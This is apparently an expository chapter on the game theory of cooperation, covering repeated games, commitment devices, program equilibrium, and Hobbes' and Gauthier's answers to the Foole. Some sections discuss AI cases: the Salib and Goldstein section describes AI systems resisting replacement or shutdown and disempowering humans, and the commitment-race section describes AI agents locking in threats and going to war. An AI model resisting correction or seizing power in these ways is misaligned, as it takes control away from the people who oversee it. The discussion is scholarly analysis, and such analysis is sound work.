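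Cooperation fails in the standard example when the players know which round is the last. If that is round 10, neither can be punished later for defecting in it. Since both will defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating in round 9 brings no reward, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each player ends up with 20 points instead of 70. A fixed-term contract has the same problem at its final delivery. The argument works only if a single round has just one equilibrium. The stag hunt has more than one, and players can threaten to end with the worse one, so a known last round doesn't rule out all punishment.

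### Partners that retaliation can't reach

The threshold of 1/6 applies only if a player notices every defection by the other. Suppose she notices each one only with probability *d*. The defector still gains one extra point, but now loses 5 points in each later round only with probability *d*, so the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 5*d*). If she notices one defection in ten, δ has to be at least 2/3. If she notices one in a hundred, it has to be at least about 0.95. A person who relies on an AI system for work that she can't check, such as a long piece of software or a legal search, may be in this position. Better monitoring lowers the threshold even if the punishment stays the same.

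Retaliation also has to reach whoever defected. If an AI agent's developer will probably discard it after one task, so that the chance of another round is below one in six, later retaliation is too unlikely to deter it. Developers can also copy an agent, rename it or erase its memory, so that the sanction falls on a successor that did nothing. The successor's losses matter to the original agent if both work towards the same long-term goal, but not if the original wants only to complete its present task. An alternative is to punish the company that runs the agent, which has money and a reputation to lose. This works as long as the company controls what the agent does.

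The last difficulty is that a player may become too strong for retaliation to deter her. Retaliation works in the standard example because it cuts the defector's payoff from 7 to 2. Suppose player 1 becomes so capable that she can get 6 a round without any cooperation. By the formula (T − R)/(T − P), her threshold rises from 1/6 to (8 − 7)/(8 − 6) = 1/2. Once she can get 7 on her own, it reaches 1, and she has no reason to keep cooperating, however patient she is. If she can also permanently disable the other player, that player may be unable to retaliate at all.

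### Contracts and property for AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from this last danger. It considers future AI systems that can do most human work, pursue long-term plans and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Under present law, such a system is its developer's property. If its goals match the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one that matches by 80%. A replaced system can't achieve its goals, so it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act more forcefully. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's dominant strategy is to disempower or destroy the other, although both would be better off at peace.

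They argue that the obvious legal remedies fail. Threatening the system with punishment adds little deterrence because it already expects its owner to switch it off, so in terms of *pF*, the extra loss from breaking the law is close to zero. A treaty in which each side promises not to attack would also fail, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. As AI systems grow more powerful, people can't credibly promise to respect a right not to be shut down without good cause. Such a right also benefits the AI only by making people worse off by a similar amount, so it often doesn't resolve the dilemma.

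Salib and Goldstein propose instead that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations can. They don't think voting or other political rights are needed. People might offer an AI system computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a cancer. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and each side values what it gets more than what it gives. As such bargains accumulate, each side comes to expect more from future trade than it could win by attacking. The system would also have something to lose, so fines and damages could deter it from fraud or violence. This is Myerson's point about officials, who obey when somebody can take away their future rewards.

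In the standard example, if the stronger player can get 7 a round without cooperation, an agreement that also gives her 7 won't keep her cooperating. If trade raises the payoff from cooperation to 7.5, the threshold falls from 1 to (8 − 7.5)/(8 − 7) = 1/2, and a fairly patient player keeps the peace. For the proposal to work, trade therefore has to give the AI system more than it could get by itself after a victory.

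Salib and Goldstein use the economic principle of comparative advantage to answer commentators who doubt that people will have anything to sell once AI systems do everything better. Suppose an AI system earns 1,000 an hour from research and could do an hour's bookkeeping faster than any person. It would still earn more by paying a person 20 for the bookkeeping and spending its own time on research.

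That answer depends on AI labour being scarce. If running another copy of the system costs 2 an hour, nobody needs to pay a person 20. Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade, while a system strong enough to attack could take what people own instead of trading for it. It might value our land and electricity more than our bookkeeping. Salib and Goldstein claim only that worthwhile bargains may remain possible for much longer than many people expect, and they accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

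Another worry is that AI systems would use contract and property rights to gain power and then attack from a stronger position. Salib and Goldstein think this is less likely than it seems, because the same rights make peace more profitable. But while wealth gives a system more to lose from conflict, it also raises what the system could get on its own, which weakens any threat to stop trading with it.

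The courts that would enforce these contracts are also players, and for now people run them. Salib and Goldstein doubt that people can bind themselves to respect an AI system's right not to be shut down. The same doubt may apply to its bank account, which a legislature could confiscate once it held enough to be worth taking, much as Myerson's ruler gains by convicting his officials. They would reply that confiscation ends a profitable trade, whereas shutting down an unwanted system does not. This gives people a reason to honour the contracts as long as they expect to gain more from future trade than from confiscation.

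## Commitments made in advance

If a legislature had no power to confiscate an AI system's savings, people could make bargains with the system that they can't make now, because it wouldn't need to fear losing what it earned. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in 1956 and again in 1960 that a player can end up better off by giving up some of its options, because the other players respond to the options it still has. An agent choosing alone can ignore an option it doesn't want, but in a game that option can do harm even if it is never used, because the other players know about it.

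The usual illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight towards each other and each can drive on or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the game these payoffs.

| | Player 2 drives on | Player 2 swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 drives on | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

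Suppose player 1 throws her steering wheel out of the window and player 2 sees it. Because she can no longer swerve, he gets −9 if he drives on and 1 if he swerves. He therefore swerves, and she gets 5.

### Promising to cooperate

The same move fails in the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma. If player 1 irrevocably binds herself to cooperate, player 2 gets 8 by defecting and 7 by cooperating. He defects, and she gets 1 instead of the 2 she would have had without the commitment. Binding herself to defect changes nothing, since he expected that anyway. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also notes that no unconditional, one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

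A conditional commitment does better. If player 1 binds herself to copy player 2's choice, his best reply is to cooperate, and both get 7. But she would gain by defecting once he has cooperated, so something has to stop her. Whether she has a reason to keep her word when nothing stops her is a separate question.

For the commitment to work, player 2 has to know about it, but he doesn't need to be certain that it is real. Suppose he thinks it is real with probability *q* and expects her to defect if it isn't. Cooperating then brings him 7*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 6*q* on average, and defecting brings 2, so he cooperates if *q* is at least 1/6.

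A commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Player 1 gains one point by breaking her word, so any deposit she would forfeit by doing so has to be worth more than one point to her. Finally, she has to commit before player 2 chooses. If he has already defected, her promise can't change that. In Chicken, a driver who throws out her steering wheel after the other driver has done the same only ensures that they crash.

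Conditional commitments can also involve many parties. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the example of US states that have committed to giving all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have made the same commitment.

### Ruling out some actions

A player can also rule out some actions without settling on one, as a candidate does by promising not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. *Bilateral Commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2006) analyses what two players can achieve this way. Each player chooses a number from a range, such as a tax rate or a quantity of output. Payoffs change continuously with these choices, and for any choice by the other player, each player's payoff has a single peak. Before choosing, both players simultaneously and irrevocably restrict themselves to part of their range. Each then sees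 the other's restriction and picks a number from what is left.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, each can make up to 6 tonnes at no cost, and the price per tonne is 12 minus their total output. Without commitments, each makes 4 tonnes and earns 16. If firm 1 commits to making exactly 6 tonnes and firm 2 makes no commitment, firm 2 earns the most by making 3. The price is then 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. Both outcomes are equilibria of the game with commitments. The firms would maximize their combined earnings by making 3 tonnes each and earning 18 each, but they can't reach this outcome by restricting their own outputs.

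The main theorem shows that the players can reach any achievable outcome with a simple pair of commitments. One player commits to a single number. The other rules out everything above, or everything below, its best reply to that number, and then plays that reply. In every achievable outcome, at least one player is therefore doing what it would have done without restricting itself. The firms cannot reach 3 tonnes each, because each would rather make 4.5 if the other made 3.

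The theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, which has two actions instead of a range, but mutual cooperation is out of reach there for the same reason, which is that neither player is making a best reply. Bade and colleagues prove that reachable outcomes are almost never efficient, so some other outcome would usually be better for both players. Letting the players commit in several steps doesn't help. Still, the journal version, *Bilateral commitment* (2009), shows that in some games the players can reach an outcome that beats every equilibrium of the original game. The working paper applies the idea to tax treaties. Two countries that compete for investment can slow a race to the bottom by limiting the rates they may set, even if no international authority can punish them.

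### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Conditional commitments are more powerful than unconditional ones, but they can contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two retailers who each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similar problems arise in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's action, their commitments don't determine whether they both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is possible.

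Kalai and colleagues solve this by making each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. A retailer's advertisement must specify a price for every advertisement the other retailer might place. Their example for the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a tough or flexible lawyer, or choose directly whether to cooperate or be aggressive. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs of the standard example, player 1 gets the following:

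| Player 1's choice | Player 2: flexible lawyer | Player 2: tough lawyer | Player 2: cooperates, no lawyer | Player 2: defects, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 7 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Tough lawyer | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Cooperates, no lawyer | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Defects, no lawyer | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and is better than all of them when player 2 also hires one. Two purely selfish spouses can therefore both hire flexible lawyers and get 7 each, in a game they play only once.

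Kalai and colleagues' general theorem covers any game with two players and finitely many actions. They construct one set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every pair of average payoffs the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. The devices are voluntary, so a player can instead play the original game without committing, and the other player's device then can't react to that player's choice of action.

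These are essentially the payoffs that patient players can sustain in a repeated game, but here the players need neither patience nor a second round. Like the folk theorem for repeated games, the result allows both fair and unfair outcomes and doesn't predict which the players will agree on. Conditional commitments also don't always benefit outsiders. When every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become the dominant strategy for each. Kalai and colleagues stress that their devices are mathematical constructions and leave open which could exist in practice.

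Their players also know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information by adding devices that let them reveal it under certain conditions.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs are a natural way to make such commitments, because a program's code can specify in advance how it will respond to any other program. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced a model in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

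The simplest cooperative program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two players' source code, cooperating if they are identical and defecting otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 7. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 2, so both submitting it is an equilibrium. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces the idea to work by J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee in the 1980s. Tennenholtz used the same kind of comparison to prove a folk theorem for programs.

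CliqueBot is fragile. If one player adds a blank line to the code, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Two groups of programmers who independently wrote equally cooperative programs would get 2 each whenever their programs met. A list of acceptable programs would help only with programs its author had anticipated. A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, but if both do this, each runs the other running the first, and neither finishes.

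Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison with a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no other program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return.

It isn't obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems that both might cooperate or both might defect. In fact they cooperate. Let *A* be the statement that the first program cooperates and *B* the statement that the second does. The argument goes as follows:

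1. If *A* is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true.
2. If *B* is provable, the first program finds the proof and cooperates, so *A* is true.
3. Therefore, if "*A* and *B*" is provable, it is true. The proof system can establish this by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P* itself.
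5. The system can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Both programs find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same code, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. But FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 7 when it could get 8 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits unconditional cooperators, just as player 2 exploits an unconditional promise.

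These results assume that the programs can search for proofs of any length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs with a limit on proof length. It shows that if the limit is high enough, a program of FairBot's type still cooperates with a copy of itself. The paper checks its theorems with Lean, a proof-checking program.

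Duclaux and colleagues also relax the assumption that each program sees the other's exact code. Instead, each program receives a probability for each program that the other player might have submitted. If these probabilities are the same whatever the other player submits, the programs have nothing to respond to, and the players are back in the original game. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in a simulated population where successful programs became more common.

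Even a player with full access to an opponent's code may be unable to prove how it will behave. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and it is very hard to prove anything useful about a large neural network. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to read the opponent's code, write a program in reply and improve that program using feedback from the game. This worked in several small coordination games and in a game about gathering food on a grid. But a language model can misread code, so a player might exploit this method with a program that only looks cooperative.

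### Simulating the other player

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) offers a sturdier alternative to Tennenholtz's exact copies: a program that can simulate the other player's program without getting stuck. With a small probability ε, it cooperates straight away. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies the action it sees. If both players submit this program, each simulation starts another until one eventually cooperates without simulating further. Each program above it in the chain then copies that action, so both players cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain is 19 simulations long on average.

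The program also deters defection. Against a player who always defects, it cooperates with probability ε, so the defector gets 2 + 6ε on average, or 2.3 if ε is 5%. A cooperator gets 7. Defecting is no better than cooperating as long as 1 − ε is at least 1/6. The discount factor in the repeated game has the same threshold, because each simulation works like an earlier round that the program responds to.

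*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to more than two players. With three players, each program may have to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. The paper's programs avoid this by first drawing a random number of imaginary earlier rounds. They then simulate all the programs in those rounds, giving them random numbers that make each simulated program draw fewer rounds than the program simulating it. The process therefore always ends, and the programs can identify which player defected first.

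The source of the random numbers determines whether this can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact copies can. Cooper and colleagues prove that a folk theorem like his holds if all the programs draw on one shared sequence, provided each player gets strictly more than its guaranteed minimum. If each program has its own random numbers, some equilibria are lost.

They show this with three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, but any two pirates can hire lawyers and enforce a split of 9 each. Suppose one pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two pirates' programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each simulation shows defection about three quarters of the time. But the two simulations can differ from each other and from what the program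 actually does. Often only one pirate hires a lawyer, and enforcing the split takes two. Whatever punishment they use, the defector averages more than 10, so peaceful sharing is not an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program can fully close this gap without shared random numbers. The problem disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action. The standard example has this form, because a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 6, whatever the other does.

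### An AI that can't defect

In these models, each player's program can examine the other's and respond to what it finds. An AI system on the market might offer something simpler, a guarantee that it never defects. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, ask who would choose to use such a system.

Pairs of people meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once, each through an AI system. A share *x* of them are conditional cooperators, who get a bonus of *b* on top of the reward R when both sides cooperate. The bonus is large enough that they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. The rest are selfish. Nobody can see another person's type. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can cooperate or defect. Both then see which AI the other chose, and those with an unconstrained AI decide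 whether to cooperate.

Without the moral AI, a conditional cooperator cooperates only if she thinks that the other person will do so with a probability of at least

κ = (P − S)/(R + *b* − T + P − S).

In the standard example with a bonus of 2, the threshold share of conditional cooperators is (2 − 1)/(7 + 2 − 8 + 2 − 1) = 1/2. Below that share, everyone defects and gets 2, although many would have liked to cooperate.

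The moral AI changes this, because a conditional cooperator who sees that the other side can't defect is happy to cooperate. Some conditional cooperators will choose it if their share of the population is above

(P − S)/(R + *b* − S),

which is 1/8 in this example. Suppose that their share is 30%. In equilibrium, two thirds of them choose the moral AI. The other third choose the unconstrained AI, cooperate with anyone who has the moral AI and defect against everyone else. Selfish people never choose the moral AI, since it would prevent them from defecting. Leaving out the bonus, each group earns the following on average.

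| Group | Share of population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 70% | 3.2 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unconstrained AI | 10% | 3.0 |
| Conditional cooperators with the moral AI | 20% | 2.8 |

Everyone earns more than the 2 they would get without the moral AI. Its users earn the least, but the bonus for mutual cooperation makes both choices worth 3.4 to a conditional cooperator.

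Ao and Wu then assume that types with higher material payoffs slowly become more common. Selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators because they can exploit users of the moral AI, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. As that share approaches 1/8, use of the moral AI falls to zero, and everyone defects again, earning 2 points each. Without the moral AI, everyone would have defected from the start and both types would have earned the same, so the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 30%.

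Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems with moral constraints may lose out to systems without them, because they have to pass up profitable actions. Ao and Wu reach a similar conclusion for almost the opposite reason. In their model, the constraint makes the moral AI attractive, and the AI's success drives out the people who want it.

They test the result with three extensions. In one, each person sees the other's AI only with probability ρ. If ρ is high enough (above 1/4 in this example), the cutoff rises from 1/8 to 1/(8ρ). At ρ = 1/2, the moral AI disappears once the share of conditional cooperators falls to 25%. A commitment that is harder to see attracts fewer users, so it does less damage.

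Another extension lets the constraint fail occasionally, leaving the user free to defect. If it fails 10% of the time, the share of conditional cooperators below which demand vanishes falls from 12.5% to about 11.5%. The other side still trusts the moral AI enough to cooperate, while its users sometimes get to defect, so the AI is attractive to a smaller group of conditional cooperators.

In the last extension, people can refuse to deal with each other once they have seen the other's AI. In one equilibrium, everybody chooses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish people choose it, because otherwise nobody will deal with them. Everyone earns 7, so no type has an advantage. However, there are other equilibria in which selfish people earn more, and the model doesn't predict which one a population will reach.

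The right to refuse helps because the moral AI promises to cooperate unconditionally. An AI that worked like the flexible lawyer, cooperating only with systems under the same constraint, would get 7 with its own kind, and the rest couldn't exploit it. It would also suit selfish users, so its success wouldn't depend on how many people enjoy cooperating. The erosion that Ao and Wu describe therefore affects only constrained systems that must cooperate with everybody. But a conditional AI has to know what the other system is bound to do, which is harder to find out than its brand.

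### Racing to commit first

Conditional commitments can support many ways of dividing the gains from cooperation, and players will usually disagree about which is best. In Chicken, each player wants the other to swerve. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this disagreement gives agents a reason to commit as early as possible, and that the result can be disastrous.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect. The agent that commits first can therefore dictate terms to the one that commits later. Which agent counts as first depends on whether an agent has already learned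 of the other's commitment when it makes its own, not on clock time.

If neither driver has committed yet, both may throw out their steering wheels without seeing the other do it, and each then gets −9. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a probability *p* that player 2 has already thrown out his wheel, and that otherwise he will swerve. If she throws out hers, she gets −9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average. If she keeps it and swerves, she gets *p* + 3(1 − *p*). Throwing it out is still better for her as long as *p* is below 1/6, so if each driver thinks the other is that unlikely to have done it, both will throw out their wheels and crash.

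Agents can end up in the same position while trying to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each rewrite their own code to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Their standards of fairness differ slightly, so a demand that seems reasonable to one seems like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, neither can back down, and they go to war. Both would have done better to learn more before committing, but each was afraid of falling behind.

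People make threats too, but they rarely take them that far. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might do so more often. They could make drastic commitments just by changing their code, and others could verify those commitments more easily. Some might also be too powerful to retaliate against, or care little about their reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious, and says he holds his claims weakly.

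*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes that agents avoid looking at each other's commitments until they have made their own, and that they make their punishments proportionate. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. These punishments add up until both have 47%, so each loses only a few points over a small disagreement. But if each demanded 70% and left the other 30%, the same rule would destroy the whole pie.

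The post's author later found what may be a fatal flaw. Each agent does better if it adds an exception and gives in to anyone who committed without knowing about the exception. Giving in avoids a fight, and it can't encourage those agents to commit, since they didn't know it would happen. But if agents add this exception, those who blindly commit to extreme demands win after all, and the race may begin again.

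Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead look for a safe Pareto improvement, an agreement that leaves no player worse off however they would have played the original game. This doesn't require the players to agree on what is fair, which can be difficult. In Chicken, for example, a player who expects the other to give way would refuse to toss a coin for who swerves.

In the example, player 2 has a third action, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it, since swerving is always better for him. Before playing, the players sign a binding agreement that each will secretly write "drive on" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that what they write will determine what they do.

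| | Player 2 writes "drive on" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "drive on" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 writes "drive on", for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 gives him 3 of her 8 points, so she ends with 5 and he ends with 3. If both write it, a lottery has them both drive on with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise, which gives each player −2 points on average.

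Every payoff in this table is half the payoff in the original game plus 2.5. Halving all the numbers and adding a constant doesn't change which choice is better, so the players should write down whatever they would have done on the road. Whatever that is, neither gets less than before, and they lose much less if they clash. They don't need to agree on who would have won.

Such agreements exist for many games, especially if the players can make payments to each other or to outsiders. An earlier paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), covers promises that others can check afterwards by watching what the players do, including promises not to use certain actions. But the method assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way. A player who takes more risks because a clash has become less harmful could undo the benefit. The players also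 need a way to bind themselves jointly before either does so alone, because a driver who has already thrown out her steering wheel can't sign an agreement that might require her to swerve.

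## Whether it is rational to keep an agreement when breaking it pays

A missing steering wheel, a deposit or a published program holds a player to her word whether or not she still wants to keep it. Suppose two strangers playing the standard example have none of these. They agree to cooperate, and player 1, who moves first, does. Nobody is watching, no court will hear of it, and the two will never meet again. Player 2 can now keep the agreement and get 7, or break it and get 8. By backward induction he breaks it, and if player 1 had been able to predict this, she would not have cooperated.

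### The Foole

Thomas Hobbes discussed this case in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. He held that peace depends on people performing their covenants, and he imagined an opponent, the "Foole", who doubts this. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people may call it unjust to break them, but he asks why injustice should be against reason. Since everyone has to look after his own survival and contentment, it seems reasonable to keep or break a covenant, whichever serves him better. The temptation is greatest when the prize is a kingdom, because the winner no longer needs to fear anyone's power or mind their reproaches.

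Hobbes thinks that promises are not valid covenants when neither party has performed and no power can make them, because each has reason to fear the other. So the Foole's question arises only if the other party has already performed, as player 1 has, or if a power can compel performance.

Hobbes then argues that breaking the covenant is imprudent. He judges a choice by what the person could foresee, so a breach that happens to turn out well may still have been imprudent. In a state of war nobody can survive without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so allies will accept or keep him only by mistake, which he can't count on. Seizing a kingdom by rebellion is also imprudent, because the rebel can't reasonably expect to win it, and if he does, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

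In this reply, Hobbes accepts the Foole's standard, the agent's own benefit, but argues that the Foole miscalculates it. The argument is Becker's theory of deterrence with expulsion as the punishment. If expulsion costs 50 points, a breach that gains one point is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2%. This is sound advice for people who tend to overestimate their ability to avoid discovery. But a secret breach reveals nothing to others, and the argument does not apply to player 2 or to a Foole who breaks covenants only when the chance of discovery is 1%. Hobbes gives good reasons to think that such cases are rare, but no reason to keep the covenant when one occurs.

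### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier concedes that keeping an agreement may be worse for the person who keeps it, and that she may know this, but he still calls it rational. Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that Gauthier, unlike many writers, doesn't tell egoists that morality and self-interest coincide.

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser picks the best available action at each moment, whatever it agreed earlier. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* describes a constrained maximiser as thinking about joint strategies, which assign one action to each player. She does her part in the joint strategy that rational bargainers would agree on, provided she is assured that the others will do theirs. She defects against anyone she expects to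 defect. She feels no guilt and ranks outcomes the same way as a straightforward maximiser, so her payoffs are still 8, 7, 2 and 1.

Gauthier asks which of these dispositions a person would do better to have. He compares two arguments, which the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel later examined in detail. In the argument Gauthier rejects, other people cooperate with some fixed probability *c*, whatever the agent's disposition. A constrained maximiser then gets 7 when they cooperate and 2 when they don't, or 2 + 5*c* on average, while a straightforward maximiser averages 2 + 6*c*. In the argument he accepts, whether others cooperate depends on what they can tell about the agent's disposition. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, so she always gets 2. A constrained maximiser gets 7 when she meets another constrained maximiser and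 2 otherwise, so if they make up a share *r* of the population, she averages 2 + 5*r*.

People are not that easy to read, and Gauthier assumes only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained one deceives and exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect and get 2.

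A constrained maximiser meets her own kind with probability *r*, and mutual recognition then brings her 7 instead of 2. With probability 1 − *r* she meets a straightforward maximiser, and if he exploits her she gets 1 instead of 2. On average she gets

2 + 5*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting a constrained one, which brings 8 instead of 2, so he averages

2 + 6*rq*.

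Her disposition pays better if 5*rp* > 6*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing by 5*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 6/5 + (1 − *r*)/(5*r*).

The fewer constrained maximisers there are, the better they have to be at recognising each other without falling for an impostor.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 21 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 25% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.22 |

Suppose *p* is 90% and *q* is 50%, a ratio of 1.8. If half the population are constrained maximisers, their average payoff is 4 and everyone else's is 3.5. If only a tenth are, their average is 2 and everyone else's is 2.3. The two dispositions do equally well when a quarter of the population are constrained maximisers.

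The standard example also favors Gauthier's argument because the victim of a breach loses only one point compared with mutual defection. If a lone cooperator got −8 instead of 1, the ratio would have to exceed 3.2 instead of 1.4 at a share of one half. People therefore need to be much better judges of character when a breach could ruin them than when it would cause only a small loss.

Sugden stresses that Gauthier's result is conditional. It shows that constrained maximisation pays if people can read each other well enough and enough of them are already constrained. Gauthier granted that it would not pay in a world of Fooles. He thought that we live in a better world, but this is an informal judgment about real people and not part of the proof.

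### Who is reading whom

In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) doubts the judgment and accuses both Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank of the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". Frank had argued that emotions and facial expressions reveal people's dispositions. Binmore notes that Charles Darwin considered and rejected much the same idea, and that newspapers often report successful deceptions.

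Agents also have a motive to get better at deceiving. Parfit observes that the best disposition would be to look trustworthy while remaining straightforwardly self-interested, because such a person enters every agreement and keeps only those that benefit them. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to do this. But how translucent they are depends partly on how hard they try to hide their disposition. If practice raises *q* from 50% to 80% while *p* stays at 90%, *p*/*q* falls to 1.125. That is below 1.2, so being a constrained maximiser isn't advantageous even when nearly everyone is one.

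Players must be able to judge each other's character, and *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this ability must also be common knowledge. Each player must know how well the other can read her, know that the other knows this, and so on. Otherwise, neither can tell what the other will do.

The same article notes that many of Gauthier's interpreters assume a series of encounters when they explain how people come to know each other's dispositions. The assumption is natural, since we mostly judge a stranger's honesty by what the stranger has done before. But if others will learn of a breach, even a straightforward maximiser has an ordinary reason to avoid it. She then behaves differently from a constrained maximiser only when a breach would stay secret, and people can't learn from past conduct how someone behaves when nobody finds out.

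The share *r* raises a different problem. Gauthier's agent takes everyone else's disposition as given and looks for her own best disposition. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the calculation to include accidental exploitation, but argues that it suits only a single newcomer to a population of people who simply follow rules. If two rational players confront each other, each has to choose a disposition while the other is choosing one too. With *p* at 90% and *q* at 50%, they face this game:

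| | Player 2 constrained | Player 2 straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 constrained | 6.5, 6.5 | 1.5, 5 |
| Player 1 straightforward | 5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which both players become constrained maximisers and one in which both remain straightforward maximisers. Player 1 should become constrained only if she thinks the probability that player 2 will do so is above one quarter, and the same applies to player 2. A newcomer to a population can find out what share of it follows the rule, but two rational players have no such information and can't predict each other's choices from rationality alone. Franssen concludes that both would choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

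### From a good disposition to a rational act

Suppose that all the conditions hold, and that a person really does better as a constrained maximiser. Gauthier's answer to the Foole still needs another step:

1. It is in this person's interest to be disposed to keep her agreements.
2. If it is in a person's interest to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. Therefore it is rational for her to keep her agreements, even when breaking one would pay.

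Binmore also objects that Gauthier's disposition assumes a commitment without saying so. The prisoner's dilemma has no move called "become a constrained maximiser". If there is such a move and it binds, it is a commitment device like the flexible lawyer in the divorce example. Everyone agrees that such devices can benefit the player who has one, but adding one changes the game. If the move doesn't bind, player 2 still has to choose between payoffs of 7 and 8 after player 1 has cooperated.

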